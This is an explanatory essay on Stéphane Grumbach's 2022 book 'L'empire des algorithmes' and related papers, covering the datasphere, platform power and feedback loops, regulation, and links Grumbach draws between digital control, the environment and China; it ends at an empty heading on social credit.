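# Stéphane Grumbach's "L'empire des algorithmes" (2022): its argument and its reception

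## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*L'empire des algorithmes* (2022), in English "The Empire of Algorithms", is a French book by the computer scientist Stéphane Grumbach about how digital systems affect political power. According to the publisher's summary, these systems make it possible to control people and environments in real time, which brings new powers to prominence and forces the state to find a new place among them. The book also argues that societies are going through these changes while having to adapt to new environmental conditions, and that anyone who looks at the digital change on its own will misunderstand it.

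### The author and the record

Grumbach, a research director at Inria, France's national institute for digital science and technology, worked on databases before he began studying politics. In the short biography *Stéphane Grumbach* (2020), the Berlin arts centre HKW mentions an algorithm he designed for compressing DNA sequences, and describes his later move towards the effects of digital systems on society. According to Dunod's author page *Stéphane Grumbach*, he used to direct IXXI, a complex systems institute in Lyon. Complex systems are those whose parts interact so closely that no single part explains the behaviour of the whole. He also teaches at Sciences Po in Paris.

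According to GEODE's profile *Stéphane Grumbach*, he spent part of his career in China, where he headed a Sino-European computer science laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and was scientific councillor at the French embassy. He has also run Inria's international relations and has close ties to the Research Institute for Humanity and Nature in Kyoto. GEODE lists his research topics as including information asymmetries (when one party knows much more than those it deals with), planetary boundaries and the competition between the United States and China.

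Grumbach belongs to GEODE ("Géopolitique de la datasphère"), a research and training centre led by the university Paris 8. Its director, the geopolitics scholar Frédérick Douzet, describes its programme in the editorial *Du cyberespace à la datasphère* (2020). Geographers, lawyers and political scientists work there with computer scientists to map the world's data as something states compete over, and to use that data as evidence about other conflicts. A book on the geopolitics of algorithms fits this programme closely.

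Armand Colin published the book in May 2022, in its series Objectif monde. It has 216 pages, with notes, an index and a three-page bibliography, so it is probably an essay for general readers more than a research monograph. Both the catalogue record and Dunod's page give the subtitle as *Une géopolitique du contrôle à l'ère de l'anthropocène*, "a geopolitics of control in the age of the Anthropocene", with no mention of China or the West. The cataloguers chose seven subject headings, none of them a country, including the political side of algorithms, the Anthropocene, geopolitics and global environmental change.

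The record has no list of chapters, and the publisher's summary is nine sentences long, the last of which is praise. The best guide to the reasoning behind the summary is the series of papers that Grumbach published between 2015 and 2021, some alone and some with co-authors from law, biology and archaeology. The closest in date is Grumbach and van der Leeuw's *The evolution of knowledge processing and the sustainability conundrum* (2021), which came out five months before the book and discusses many of the same topics, including the power of platforms over states and the environmental changes since the 1950s.

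The papers are no substitute for the book, though, because a claim in a joint paper also belongs to the co-author, and Grumbach's own tone shifted from one paper to the next. In *Qu'est-ce que l'intermédiation algorithmique ?* (2015), an article for the bulletin of the French computing society, he accepted that people had reason to worry about the platforms, but attributed much of the resistance to a conservative illusion about saving obsolete industries. He ended by saying that the platforms offered great hope for managing resources. Six years later, he and van der Leeuw wrote of invasive control over people, and one future they considered was a society controlled so closely that it stays within environmental limits. A reader could not have predicted a good deal of this from the 2015 article, and the book may likewise contain arguments that neither paper suggests.

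### The thesis, step by step

According to the publisher's summary, digital devices and programs matter little compared with the social, economic and political changes that come with them. The rest of the summary depends on the claim that digital systems transform how information moves and allow real-time control over a growing share of "actors". These include people as well as environmental, biological and technological actors, so a river fitted with sensors or a delivery van would presumably count.

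The 2021 paper gives a clearer idea of what such control could involve. Grumbach and van der Leeuw distinguish two ways of using computers. From the 1950s on, administrations and scientists mostly moved existing work onto machines. A census was still a table with fixed columns, though quicker to search, and a climate model still informed people who then had to decide what to do. The platforms that appeared in the 1990s instead record what their users do, automatically form new categories from those records, and act on the result by recommending a product or matching a driver with a passenger.

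Whoever runs such a system has power over the exchanges that pass through it. This is why, in the publisher's summary, the balance of power changes, new forces emerge, and public authority has to reposition itself. The publisher does not name the new forces, but in Grumbach's 2015 article they are the large platforms, which the state watches and tries to regulate with little effect. He counted most global platforms as American and nearly a third of the large ones as Chinese, and found no important one in Europe. A European government in conflict with a platform was therefore in conflict with a foreign company, which is one reason to treat the subject as geopolitics.

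Beyond a shift of power, the summary describes societies that have to rebuild both their political organisation and their means of establishing the truth, while algorithms make a large part of human activity obsolete. The earlier papers contain examples of both. On obsolescence, the 2015 article describes how an author can now directly hire the various professionals who make a book and sell it through Amazon, so the publishing house loses its hold on the process. Taxi companies were in a worse position, and Grumbach thought their economic survival illusory.

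Grumbach and van der Leeuw argued that platforms let everyone speak in public, and that this weakened both older institutions and people's attachment to a common truth. But they thought the environmental crisis had probably done more than technology to make people distrust science and politics, a judgement they did not support with any measurement. If they are right, better regulation of social networks would not remove the main source of the distrust.

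The publisher ends the summary by arguing that digital systems are affecting a society at the start of an immense change, its adaptation to new environmental conditions, and that it is "illusory" to think about them outside that process. The process is called the Anthropocene, the proposed geological period in which human activity has become a main force shaping the Earth. Douzet notes that scientists argue vigorously over the concept. Grumbach and van der Leeuw also use the term for the political situation that the environmental crisis creates, and this second sense does not depend on what geologists decide.

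The publisher also places both changes within the Great Acceleration, the steep rise since the 1950s in many measures of human activity and environmental change. *On the age of computation in the epoch of humankind*, an essay from Germany's Max Planck Society, lists energy use, economic output, fertiliser consumption and population growth among these measures. It dates the turning point to about 1950, when the computer revolution also began.

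The publisher's summary describes this timing as remarkable. The 2021 paper partly explains it. Grumbach and van der Leeuw point out that awareness of the damage grew alongside computing, as did the damage itself. The physicist Edward Teller warned the American oil industry about it in 1959, and in 1967 scientists had a physically realistic climate model that ran on a computer, so some of the awareness came from computing. It is harder to explain why computing and the damage took off together. In *Digital Revolution or Anthropocenic Feedback?* (2018), Grumbach and the biologist Olivier Hamant explored the idea that digital organisation is itself a response to scarce resources. The publisher's summary makes no such causal claim. It concludes that nobody should study the two changes apart, but their coincidence in time is weak support for that conclusion.

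### The datasphere and the platform

Grumbach's account of power relies heavily on two terms from the papers. The first is the datasphere, meaning all digital data taken as one system. The *Hello Datasphere Framing Paper* (2022), from the Datasphere Initiative, an organisation concerned with how societies govern data, traces the word back to the 1980s. But Douzet credits Grumbach with the first theory of the datasphere, which he worked out with the jurist Jean-Sylvestre Bergé. Bergé and Grumbach (2016), in *We need new laws to regulate the world's newest frontier*, explained the idea to general readers by comparing it to the hydrosphere, all the water on Earth.

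In the comparison between the datasphere and the hydrosphere, the bit corresponds to the water molecule. Data sits in storage or travels through networks, as water rests in lakes or runs in rivers. Data also moves in a cycle. People and machines everywhere give off small amounts of it, which flow into storage and processing centres and come back to them in another form. A phone's position, for example, might go out as one among millions and return as a traffic forecast. Like the oceans, the datasphere follows its own dynamics but has a physical basis. In their article for The Conversation, Bergé and Grumbach list data centres, undersea cables and satellites, and put the electricity this equipment uses at about 10% of the world's production.

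The two authors wanted to know whether public international law should treat data as it already treats the sea, rivers, the atmosphere and outer space, as a space with rules of its own. To ask that, they first had to describe data as a single space. In a later paper, *The 'Datasphere', Data Flows Beyond Control, and the Challenges for Law* (2018), they and Vincenzo Zeno-Zencovich distinguished the datasphere, which is about data, from the more familiar "cyberspace", which they use to mean mostly networks, from cables to software, and the social activities that these allow.

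The analogy with water has limits, because copying a file leaves the original in place, while water that flows out of a lake is lost to it. As the Datasphere Initiative observes, the same data can also belong to several datasets at once, and people constantly create new data by recombining the old. Scarcity, which drives most disputes over water, therefore works differently for data, and what matters is who has access to data and who can process it.

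The 2016 definition is of little help on that point because it deliberately leaves control out. In the version that Douzet quotes, the system consists of all data, whoever controls the network or the services that run on it. A geopolitics of control needs more, and the 2021 paper provides some of it by dividing the datasphere into three levels. Large data centres form the core, connections and intermediary companies surround them, and phones, computers, cameras and sensors make up the edge. Grumbach and van der Leeuw reported that in 2010 data centres held about a third of all stored data and the edge about two thirds, and they expected the proportions to be reversed by 2025. People would still produce most data at the edge, but others would hold more and more of it elsewhere.

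Much of it ends up with intermediation platforms, digital services that connect the parties to an exchange but don't produce what is exchanged. The 2018 paper on the datasphere describes platforms as the datasphere's main support, with services that directly reach half the world's population.

Grumbach's 2015 article bases the concept on intermediation, an old activity practised by banks and travel agents. Economists call a market two-sided when an intermediary serves two groups that need each other, as a payment card serves shoppers and shops. The intermediary's work is handling information, because it has to know both sides well enough to match them. In Grumbach's view, platforms made it possible to do this from farther away. Uber matches drivers and passengers in cities where its only business is exchanging digital information. He regarded this separation of matching from production as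 the core of the digital revolution.

Grumbach describes every platform as a combination, in varying proportions, of an infrastructure of basic services, a store of data and a network of users. The network matters most for Uber and Airbnb, while Android is mainly an infrastructure on which other companies build. The definition fits some cases better than others. Grumbach himself noted that Google is wholly separate from the physical world in which it does its matching, while Amazon is only partly separate.

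He also applied the idea of intermediation to schools, which bring together pupils and teachers, to newspapers, which connect journalists with readers, and even to tax collection. He expected public institutions to undergo the same transformation as taxi firms, but more slowly, because they face less market pressure. On this view, the state regulates platforms but is also an intermediary, and platforms can take over its work.

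## How do platforms come to govern?

A platform can take over the work of a public office or a taxi company only if it is better at matching people, and that depends on what it knows about them. The publisher's summary of the book mentions a shift of power but doesn't explain the mechanism. Grumbach and van der Leeuw describe one in their 2021 paper. A company that places its service between two parties can record what both do. It soon knows more about their dealings than the institution that used to bring them together, and it can use this information asymmetry to decide who meets whom and on what terms.

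### How a platform learns

Grumbach's 2015 article divides the learning into stages. A platform first builds a service on data that already exist, such as the web pages that a search engine copies by following links, or on data that users upload. People who use the service leave traces, such as which result they clicked, and the company uses those to build further services, including personalised ones. It also records how the whole system performs and keeps adjusting it. One common method is A/B testing, in which a company shows two slightly different versions of a page to similar groups of people and keeps the one that does better.

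The older intermediary meanwhile loses contact with its customers. Grumbach's example is the search page that displays the weather, a timetable or an encyclopedia excerpt above the list of links. The reader has no reason to open the site that supplied the information, so its owner loses both the visit and the data. This is now common. Colorlib, citing the research firm SparkToro, reports that 68% of American Google searches ended without a click in early 2026. Some of those users probably gave up or rephrased their question, so the figure overstates how often Google has replaced a site. Grumbach called the general pattern a double shift of power, in which users gain choice and the platform gains their data, both at the expense of the older intermediaries.

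The datasphere's physical layout has the same imbalance. A phone at the edge holds a record of its owner's journeys, while a data centre at the core, which may well be in another country, can combine the journeys of a whole city. Grumbach and van der Leeuw expected up to 150 billion terminals by 2025, about twenty per person, and counted a billion surveillance cameras in 2020. A few companies, including Google, Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba, connect billions of people and objects.

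The paper also repeats a forecast by the market research firm IDC that the volume of new data would grow from 33 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes) in 2018 to 175 in 2025, or about 27% a year. But information asymmetry depends much more on whether a company can link data to particular people, which the forecast doesn't measure, than on volume. The paper mentions, for example, that a self-driving car can generate three terabytes an hour. At that rate, fewer than seven million cars running nonstop for a year would produce all 175 zettabytes, and most of that data would describe roads.

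Platforms group people by their behaviour rather than by fixed categories like those in a census, so the groups change as behaviour changes, and a group need not have a name. One might consist of people who shop late at night, often return things and respond well to discounts.

People can't object to an algorithm's categories if they have never heard of them, as they can to the box "self-employed" on a census form. Grumbach and van der Leeuw point out that it is often unclear on what grounds an algorithm made a choice and who should answer for it. They go too far, though, when they write that humans no longer determine what counts as signal and what as noise. A company's staff decide whether the system should maximise clicks, sales or viewing time, and that decision shapes which groupings prove useful. Elsewhere in the paper they make the more defensible claim that humans only partly decide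 the criteria, which means that people can still be held responsible.

### The two loops of a search engine

The paper explains the growth of platforms through feedback loops, chains of effects that return to their starting point. In a positive loop, the result strengthens the change that began it. Its main example is the search engine, which has two positive loops running side by side.

One of them improves the service. People search and click, their clicks show which results were useful, and the search engine uses this to rank pages better. Better results attract more people, who click more.

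The other loop brings in revenue. Google auctions the advertising space beside its results, word by word. As the number of users grows, advertisers bid more for popular words, and some turn to cheaper ones when the price gets too high. A shop that can no longer afford "running shoes" might bid on "shoes for muddy paths", a phrase that had earned Google nothing before. Google therefore earns more from the expensive words and starts to earn from cheaper ones. Each new user strengthens both loops by improving the ranking and pushing up the bids. The paper's account of the advertising loop ends with profit, but Google can presumably spend part of that profit on a better engine, which would strengthen the first loop.

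Grumbach and van der Leeuw consider these loops more powerful than network effects, the tendency of a service to become more useful as more people join it. In 2015 Grumbach still relied on a version of Metcalfe's law, which holds that the power of a network grows with the square of its number of users, because *n* people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The law fits a messaging service quite well, but someone looking for a recipe does not want to contact the other searchers and benefits from them only through the data they leave behind.

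A lot then depends on how much one more click still improves the engine. The gain may be almost nothing for a question that millions have already asked, but it could be large for rare questions, and Colorlib reports Google's figure that 15% of daily searches are completely new. Neither of Grumbach's papers measures the effect, so the claim that data loops outweigh network effects is plausible but unproven.

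Google's dominance in search, which the loops are supposed to explain, has lasted. According to the 2021 paper, Google had about 95% of the search market in most of Europe. StatCounter figures cited by the Dutch marketing agency SearchLab (2026) put its share across Europe at 88.8% in October 2026, with Microsoft's Bing at 5.6%. Part of the gap probably comes from Russia, where the local engine Yandex has 70% and Google 28%. But Google is also below 90% in the Netherlands, so there may have been a small decline. Worldwide, its share has stayed between roughly 89% and 93% since 2015, according to Search Engine Journal.

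Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $60 billion in 2014, by Grumbach's figure, to $294.7 billion in 2025, according to Colorlib, which credits Google's parent company Alphabet. Its market share could not have grown nearly as much. One would expect such revenue growth from the advertising loop, though the total also includes services such as YouTube, and advertisers were moving online anyway.

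Grumbach and van der Leeuw called the whole machinery "inexorable", but Google's market share is a weak test of that claim. It compares Google only with other search engines, while people increasingly put their questions to ChatGPT and similar tools. Search Engine Journal notes that these tools are growing outside the traditional measurements. Google's loops have kept Bing small, but they did not stop a different kind of service from attracting many users.

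Searches produce knowledge about society as a by-product. The paper argues that a search engine can use what people type to estimate the spread of an epidemic, political leanings or economic trends, and to learn about particular groups, including governments that do not protect themselves. Grumbach (2017), in *Digital Platforms*, compares this with official statistics. For two centuries states used censuses to establish what was normal, such as a typical life expectancy or unemployment rate, and then steered people towards it. Official statistics are slow and expensive to produce, whereas Alibaba can produce economic statistics for China in real time.

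Governments' own choices have also made the imbalance worse. In 2013 the G8 countries signed a charter to open public data by default, with exceptions for security, privacy and intellectual property. The platforms' data stayed mostly closed. Grumbach worried that large foreign platforms might be the ones to profit. This seems a fair concern, since they could already combine public data with their own.

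### From ranking to rule

Ride platforms introduced driver ratings to give passengers a decent ride. Previously, an employer vouched for the driver, and the state created trust by setting standards beforehand and carrying out checks afterwards. In his 2015 article, Grumbach observed that passengers can now create this trust themselves by scoring each trip, while drivers score the passengers. Once the score affects who gets work, it acts much like a licence. Passengers give the scores, but the company chooses the scale and decides what happens to drivers who score too low.

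The 2021 paper extends the argument to systems that companies built for commerce but that others now use to help make decisions about health, justice or education. Transport is the clearest case. Besides finding each driver the fastest route, an app could take account of pollution, weather and congestion, and send some drivers on longer routes to benefit the rest. It would then be allocating road space, which city authorities otherwise do with signs and lanes. Grumbach and van der Leeuw welcome this possibility because it could serve common interests, but they do not ask who would decide how much each factor counts.

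In health, they expect platforms to come between patients, researchers, pharmacies and insurers. Whoever ranks the options would influence which treatment a patient hears about first. In education, they predict a restructuring as important as the one associated with Wilhelm von Humboldt, who reformed Prussian education in the early nineteenth century. Grumbach had earlier given a more modest example. Employers were already asking young engineers for their profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code, as well as for their degree. They had thus started to use a public record on a private site for part of the certification that universities provide. The paper gives no case of a platform reorganising a school system or hospital, so its argument about those two sectors is a forecast.

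Platforms can come to govern before any authority has considered whether they should. Grumbach's 2017 paper contrasts them with traditional multinationals, which enter a country from the top and have to satisfy its authorities. Platforms enter from the bottom by reaching citizens directly, and they come into conflict with the law later, when many people already depend on the service. When London banned Uber in the autumn of 2017, the company claimed that 3.5 million people had used its app in the previous three months, and 850,000 people signed a petition against the ban. Boullier (2022), in *Puissance des plateformes numériques, territoires et souverainetés*, quotes the scholars Rahman and Thelen, who call this turning the user base into a weapon against regulators.

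Seoul blocked Uber's arrival, and a local competitor emerged. The comparison suggests that a platform is easier to refuse before it has users, though two cities are too few to prove this.

### What has regulation changed?

Grumbach and van der Leeuw wrote in 2021 that regulation "has had marginal effects", but they cited no evidence. A rule can change how a company behaves without changing its position, so whether they were right depends on which effect one looks for.

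Regulation can even strengthen a platform's position. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to remove certain pages with personal information from its search results when the people concerned asked. In a 2015 article, Grumbach accepts that this right to be forgotten is well founded but objects to how it works. European administrations lacked the means to handle the requests, so Google had to judge them, and in the process it learned what people wanted to hide. The rule considerably changed Google's conduct by giving it a decision that would normally belong to a public authority.

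The European Union has since gone much further, with its data protection regulation, the GDPR, and separate laws on digital services and digital markets. In *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, Bradford (2026) considers the effect substantial, writing that European rules govern how companies collect, process and share data, and how they design their products. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the digital markets law. Bradford puts the combined net profit of the six largest American technology firms at $500 billion for 2024, so fines of this size are small for such companies, and an order to redesign a product can cost them more.

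The EU has also begun to retreat from regulation. Bradford describes how it set out to simplify its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive binding law on artificial intelligence, to improve competitiveness. The resulting amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

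According to Bradford, the industry has so far prevented binding regulation in the United States. This is truer of Congress than of the states, some of which now have laws on advanced AI. The courts have been more active against Google. In September 2025, a federal judge who had earlier found its search monopoly illegal ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep its Chrome browser. Of all these measures, this order comes closest to addressing the loops that Grumbach and van der Leeuw describe, because it would let rivals learn from Google's users. A year later, Google still had 85% of American searches, according to StatCounter figures reproduced by Colorlib. It is too early to conclude much from that, since a rival would need time to use the shared data to build a better search engine.

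China fits the claim worst, because the state's effects on companies there are clearly not marginal. Boullier recalls that Jack Ma, whom he identifies as Alibaba's chief executive, disappeared from view for three months in 2020, and that the company was fined $2.8 billion for abusing its dominant position. Bradford writes that China has more recently adopted ambitious AI rules, and that its censorship limits the text companies may use to train their models.

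The 2021 sentence is therefore still fairly accurate about Google's dominance of search in Europe and America. It was already wrong about China when the paper came out, and it understates how much European law has changed what companies do with data.

### Who has the last word?

A more basic objection to the idea that platforms govern is that they operate with the permission of states. In *Le numérique, un pouvoir ambivalent*, a 2023 article in a journal of the *Annales des Mines*, De Jouvenel and Soupizet grant that the internet giants have unprecedented power. But they observe that these companies still depend on states for their regulatory, legal and financial setting, and cannot prosper unless the law gives their products some security.

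Bradford argues more bluntly that governments can use force and companies cannot. A firm may lobby and litigate, but it cannot complete a merger that the authorities forbid or refuse to pay a digital tax. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might not offer its products in the EU because of its rules, but he withdrew the threat within days. She concludes that the company's sovereignty amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market. She also repeats the political scientist Stephen Walt's question about which would still be around in a hundred years, Facebook or France.

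Bradford partly answers this herself by distinguishing the ability to regulate from the willingness to do so. American firms present themselves as indispensable in the race with China, and lawmakers listen. Ukraine's army communicates on the battlefield through Elon Musk's Starlink satellites, so the country's defence depends partly on his decisions. CIRIEC France (2025), introducing a chapter by Henri Verdier and Siegrid Henry, also links states' dependence on dominant technology firms to the fear of losing the political power to decide their own future. In *La domination par l'IA*, a 2026 review of Boullier's latest book, Marshall reports Boullier's stronger view that the monopolies are turning states under the rule of law into vassals.

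A better reply is that a state that can forbid a service cannot necessarily replace it. Banning a search engine does not give a government one of its own, and much of the harm falls on its own citizens. In February 2021 Australia wanted platforms to pay the media for news. Facebook responded by removing Australian news from its service for almost a week, and some health services disappeared from it as well. Facebook then backed down, which supports Bradford. But the money would come through private deals between platforms and publishers. Boullier points out that a tax would have let the government decide how to distribute it.

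This reply is strong in Europe, which has few alternatives to the American services, and weak in China or in a city like Seoul, where a local company was ready to take over.

Whether platforms govern depends partly on the definition of governing. Influencing conduct cannot be enough, because supermarkets do that too. Faravelon and Grumbach, in *Platforms as Governments*, base their case more narrowly on the part platforms play in redefining social norms and legal rules. Suzor, in *The responsibilities of platforms*, locates power in the architecture and algorithms that shape how people communicate, and notes that the companies work hard to avoid the suggestion that they govern. Yet within their services they act much like governments, writing rules that no user has negotiated and enforcing them by lowering someone's rank or closing the account.

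Platforms have no recognised right to govern. In 2015 Grumbach thought that mass adoption gave them legitimacy, as a kind of plebiscite. This is doubtful, because a person who downloads an app has only agreed to use a convenient service and can't vote on its rules afterwards. Boullier reserves the word sovereignty for states, which have a territory, a legal system and a monopoly of legitimate force. For platforms he proposes suzerainty, the medieval relation in which a lord ruled through personal ties of allegiance. Several people could hold rights over the same field, but the lord always benefited most. Similarly, users, advertisers and the platform all have some claim on an account today, and the user has nothing to bargain with because the account is free. The comparison fails in one respect, because a platform imposes the same terms on billions of strangers, which is more like a law than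 an oath between two people.

Boullier's example of digital identity shows how the powers of platforms and the state are connected. Many websites accept a Google or Facebook account as proof of who someone is, so the two companies do the work of a civil registry. But they rely on telephone numbers, and telephone operators rely on identity papers issued by the state.

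## Why does Grumbach link digital control to the environment and to China?

A state or platform that can identify people and record what they do can also try to limit how much they pollute. Grumbach returns to this possibility in several papers, which helps explain why the environment and China matter so much in his work on digital power. He suggests that digital control and environmental limits emerged at the same time, and that the control may be a response to the limits. Societies know they are damaging their environment but fail to act, and continuous monitoring might change that. East Asian governments, above all China's, may be more willing to use it than Western ones, and could set the norms for others.

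### Did scarcity produce the platforms?

In *Être chercheur dans les turbulences de la société contemporaine*, a short text about his own work, Grumbach (2021) asks what to make of two simultaneous developments: the digital revolution is leading to very invasive control of society, and awareness of environmental change is leading to limits on human activity. He counts this among the questions that anyone can understand but that no existing method can answer.

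Three years earlier, in *Digital Revolution or Anthropocenic Feedback?*, he and Hamant had tried out an answer from biology. They observed that platforms let people deal with each other directly, or "horizontally", where they once went through a hierarchy, and saw a parallel in reproduction. A water flea can reproduce asexually, making near copies of itself, which is fast and works well while conditions stay good. When food runs short, it can switch to sexual reproduction, which mixes the genes of two individuals and produces varied offspring, some of which may cope better. If societies behave in a similar way, the end of abundance may have fuelled the rise of digital exchange.

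When petrol becomes expensive, for example, a driver with three empty seats and a traveller without a car have more reason to find each other, and an app makes that easier. Grumbach and Hamant go further and predict that an increasingly autonomous digital layer might help the world's technical systems reach homeostasis, the state in which a system corrects its own deviations, as a body regulates its temperature.

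The history fits the idea badly, because computing took off in countries that were getting richer. *On the age of computation in the epoch of humankind* places its rise alongside the conversion of war economies into consumer societies and a shift from coal to oil led by Britain and America. Growth and cheap energy could have driven both the spread of computers and the environmental damage, without either causing the other. The large platforms came later, but many started in California, which had ample resources. If the scarcity is instead planetary, it is unclear how it would have influenced a company's founder. Natural selection provides the link in biology, because water fleas that failed to switch in bad times left fewer descendants, but the analogy needs an economic equivalent.

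Grumbach seems to have been aware of the difficulty. In a 2018 comment for the Research Institute for Humanity and Nature, where he was a visiting researcher, he wrote that he related the digital transformation to climate change "in a somehow teleological fashion", that is, by the purpose it might serve. But even if platforms prove useful for managing scarce resources, their usefulness does not explain why they arose.

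The word "horizontal" also describes only part of how a platform works. A driver and a passenger meet without a taxi company, but Uber sets the terms, and sexual reproduction has no equivalent of Uber. By 2021, Grumbach and van der Leeuw were writing that digital feedback loops favour the centrality of the main actors and their distance from the ground, which is nearly the opposite of a flattened hierarchy.

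Digital systems may yet help to maintain environmental homeostasis, but so far they have mostly added to the damage. Creutzig, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Digitalization and the Anthropocene*, discuss the claim that a digital service economy would need fewer materials, but note that digitalisation has historically increased environmental impacts, locally and worldwide. Krupa and Peinado, in *From Sustainability to Degrowth*, argue that it increases resource extraction and energy use. The editorial of Pour la Science's *Le numérique est-il un projet durable ?* (2023) describes the growth of digital technology as more alarming than its present footprint, but adds that the same technology helps people understand the Earth system.

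Grumbach and Hamant later became warier of efficiency. Their paper *How humans may co-exist with Earth?* (2020) argued for "suboptimal systems". The 2021 paper adopts its point that ever more optimisation may reach limits and may benefit individual players at the expense of the whole. For example, a factory that keeps no spare parts saves money until a delivery fails, and then its customers suffer too. This conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes that platforms will balance the planet, because platforms constantly optimise.

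### Why doesn't knowledge lead to action?

Computing has given societies an unusually clear view of environmental damage. In 1975 a climate model that included the ocean and the ice caps predicted that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 2°C, and later observations confirmed the trend. Yet policies have remained modest compared with the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Grumbach and van der Leeuw attribute much of this gap to the way societies sort what they observe.

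People perceive only a few features of the world, but their actions affect all of it. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States collapsed a few months after it opened in 1940 because moderate winds made it flutter in a way its designers had not considered. Engineers then added this kind of flutter to their textbooks. The authors think societies learn in much the same way, by adding a feature to their picture of the world after it has surprised them.

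The way categories form can slow this learning down. People begin by grouping things that seem alike, and the category is open at first, with fuzzy edges and room for odd cases. Later they define it and use the definition to decide what does not belong. A closed category is easy to measure, but whatever falls outside it becomes noise. The two authors believe that Western science has come to rely too heavily on closed categories, which give it a "false sense of control". People intervene with confidence, cause effects that nobody was measuring, and respond by seeking still more control. The two authors think that what has been treated as noise includes the links between sustainability and social equity, and the effects of colonialism.

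This explanation fits the bridge better than the climate. Carbon dioxide is a closed category, and models built on it predicted the warming correctly, so governments had the concept they needed. But cutting emissions costs money now, while most of the benefit comes later and much of it goes to other countries. Teller gave his early warning to people who made their living from oil. The 2021 paper mentions that elites may define problems in defence of their own interests, but it barely develops the point. Its argument works better if the missing information is about societies, such as who would lose from a policy and what they would put up with. Even then, a government that knows who would lose from a fuel tax may drop the tax for that reason.

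In his 2021 text on research, Grumbach is harder on academics than on politicians, who have to carry out an ecological transition while keeping society running. Academics are under no such pressure, he argues, but still contribute little beyond knowledge, mainly in the natural sciences. He recalls that French universities in the eighteenth century and China's imperial academies in the nineteenth lost touch with their societies, and nearly all closed after political upheavals.

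### A society within limits

Control might change people's behaviour if knowledge alone does not. Grumbach and van der Leeuw consider it possible that the outcome will be "a society controlled to stay in its safe operating space", the range of environmental conditions within which humanity can live safely. Autonomous machines would do much of the work. The form of government would be what they call biopolitics, in which the authorities continuously monitor people and respond in real time, with anything from a nudge to coercion. Monitoring debt or health would help keep society stable in the short term. Their examples for the long term are personal carbon rationing and control over people's interactions with ecosystems.

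Rationing appears only in that list, with no description of how it would work. Usually, the idea is that everyone receives a yearly allowance of emissions, and buying petrol or a plane ticket uses some of it. A nudge might be a message in June warning that three quarters of the allowance is gone, while coercion would mean blocking the sale of the ticket. Both need the same detailed records of what people buy and where they travel, many of which banks and platforms already hold.

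The authors write that they consider only how information systems evolve, not "the intentional design of political solutions". They observe that biopolitics is growing fast in the United States, East Asia and Europe. They come closest to a recommendation when they write that humanity must introduce new measures to ensure sustainability and that platforms probably have the greatest potential to provide new ways of operating. They thus endorse platforms to some extent, but not rationing or coercion, and they leave open who should be in charge.

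The controlled society also fits poorly with their own diagnosis. A tonne of carbon dioxide is an almost completely closed category, and a government that policed it closely could easily neglect soil, water or wildlife. They note that machine learning tends to produce open categories, which might detect problems nobody had defined in advance. But people can't plan around a limit, or appeal against it, if its categories keep changing, so a ration would have to either leave a lot out or become unpredictable.

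The planet's thresholds do not determine anyone's share either. How much a commuter in Lyon may emit, compared with a farmer in Mali or a steelworks, is a political question that cannot be settled with sensor data. Individuals may also be the wrong target. Deruelle and Metzger (2024), in *Quelle gouvernance pour un numérique sobre ?*, object to indiscriminate appeals for restraint in the digital sector because individual uses account for only a small part of its footprint.

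### China and Western liberty

In 2020 the geopolitics journal Hérodote published Grumbach's article *Gouvernance numérique et changement climatique* ("Digital governance and climate change"). According to Douzet, who introduced the issue, he shows how the same kinds of data and algorithms can predict climate change and analyse people's movements, purchases and social contacts in detail. This makes possible a digital form of government, which was starting to emerge in parts of Asia, particularly China. The response to Covid-19 illustrated its potential benefits and its risks for human rights. Chinese experiments drew on ideas about nature and the collective interest from ancient philosophy, which challenged Western ideas of individual liberty. She says that Grumbach wants digital technology to serve harmonious and lasting societies, but that he also warns it can destabilise democracies and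 deepen their divisions.

His paper *Digital control and the global ecosystem* extends the comparison to Japan. He argues that Western countries mostly deal with each sector separately, whereas East Asian models combine digital systems and public administration in a single vision of nature, humans and machines. He also notes a growing fear that the Anthropocene could lead to digital authoritarian regimes. A year after the *Hérodote* article, Grumbach and van der Leeuw asked whether Asian cultures, which in their view separate nature from culture less sharply, might accept machine-made categories more easily. They wrote that norms and institutions established by the West could gradually weaken in favour of frameworks promoted by Asia.

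Western countries risk weakening their liberal legal principles as well as losing influence. Liberal legal systems generally assume that people may do as they like unless a known law forbids it, and that the state needs a reason to watch a particular person. Under continuous monitoring, the state instead watches everybody and looks for reasons afterwards. Environmental limits themselves are easier to reconcile with liberalism. John Stuart Mill, one of its founding thinkers, accepted that society could restrain people who harm others, and emissions do harm others. The main conflict is over constant surveillance and whether citizens can dispute the target or the penalty.

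Covid-19 is weaker evidence for the Chinese approach than it may have looked in 2020. Grumbach and van der Leeuw wrote that some societies processed information faster and better than others, which led to gaps in mortality, and that the countries that did worse lacked tools such as digital contact tracing. Rošker (2022), in *COVID-19, Digital Tracking Control and Chinese Cosmotechnology*, also starts from the good results of what she calls the Sinic region, and looks for the ideas behind its digital technologies. But Taiwan and South Korea, which also contained the early outbreaks well, are democracies. Border controls, masks and experience of earlier epidemics probably helped too, so it is hard to say how much digital tracking contributed, and even harder to say whether ancient philosophy did.

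The appeal to philosophy needs particular care because the Chinese Communist Party makes it too. *Ecological Civilisation and the Political Limits of a Chinese Concept of Sustainability* (Goron, 2018) describes how "ecological civilisation", which President Hu Jintao endorsed in 2007, became central to the Party's green rhetoric. *La gouvernance de la « civilisation écologique » en Chine* (René, 2025) finds that the Party uses an idealised Confucian heritage to set its model against a predatory West. The Chinese experts who write about ecological credit, the environmental branch of social credit, also cite Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born defender of free markets, and Garrett Hardin, the American ecologist known for "the tragedy of the commons". This mixture of Chinese and Western sources fits poorly with a contrast between two civilisations.

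### Social credit in practice

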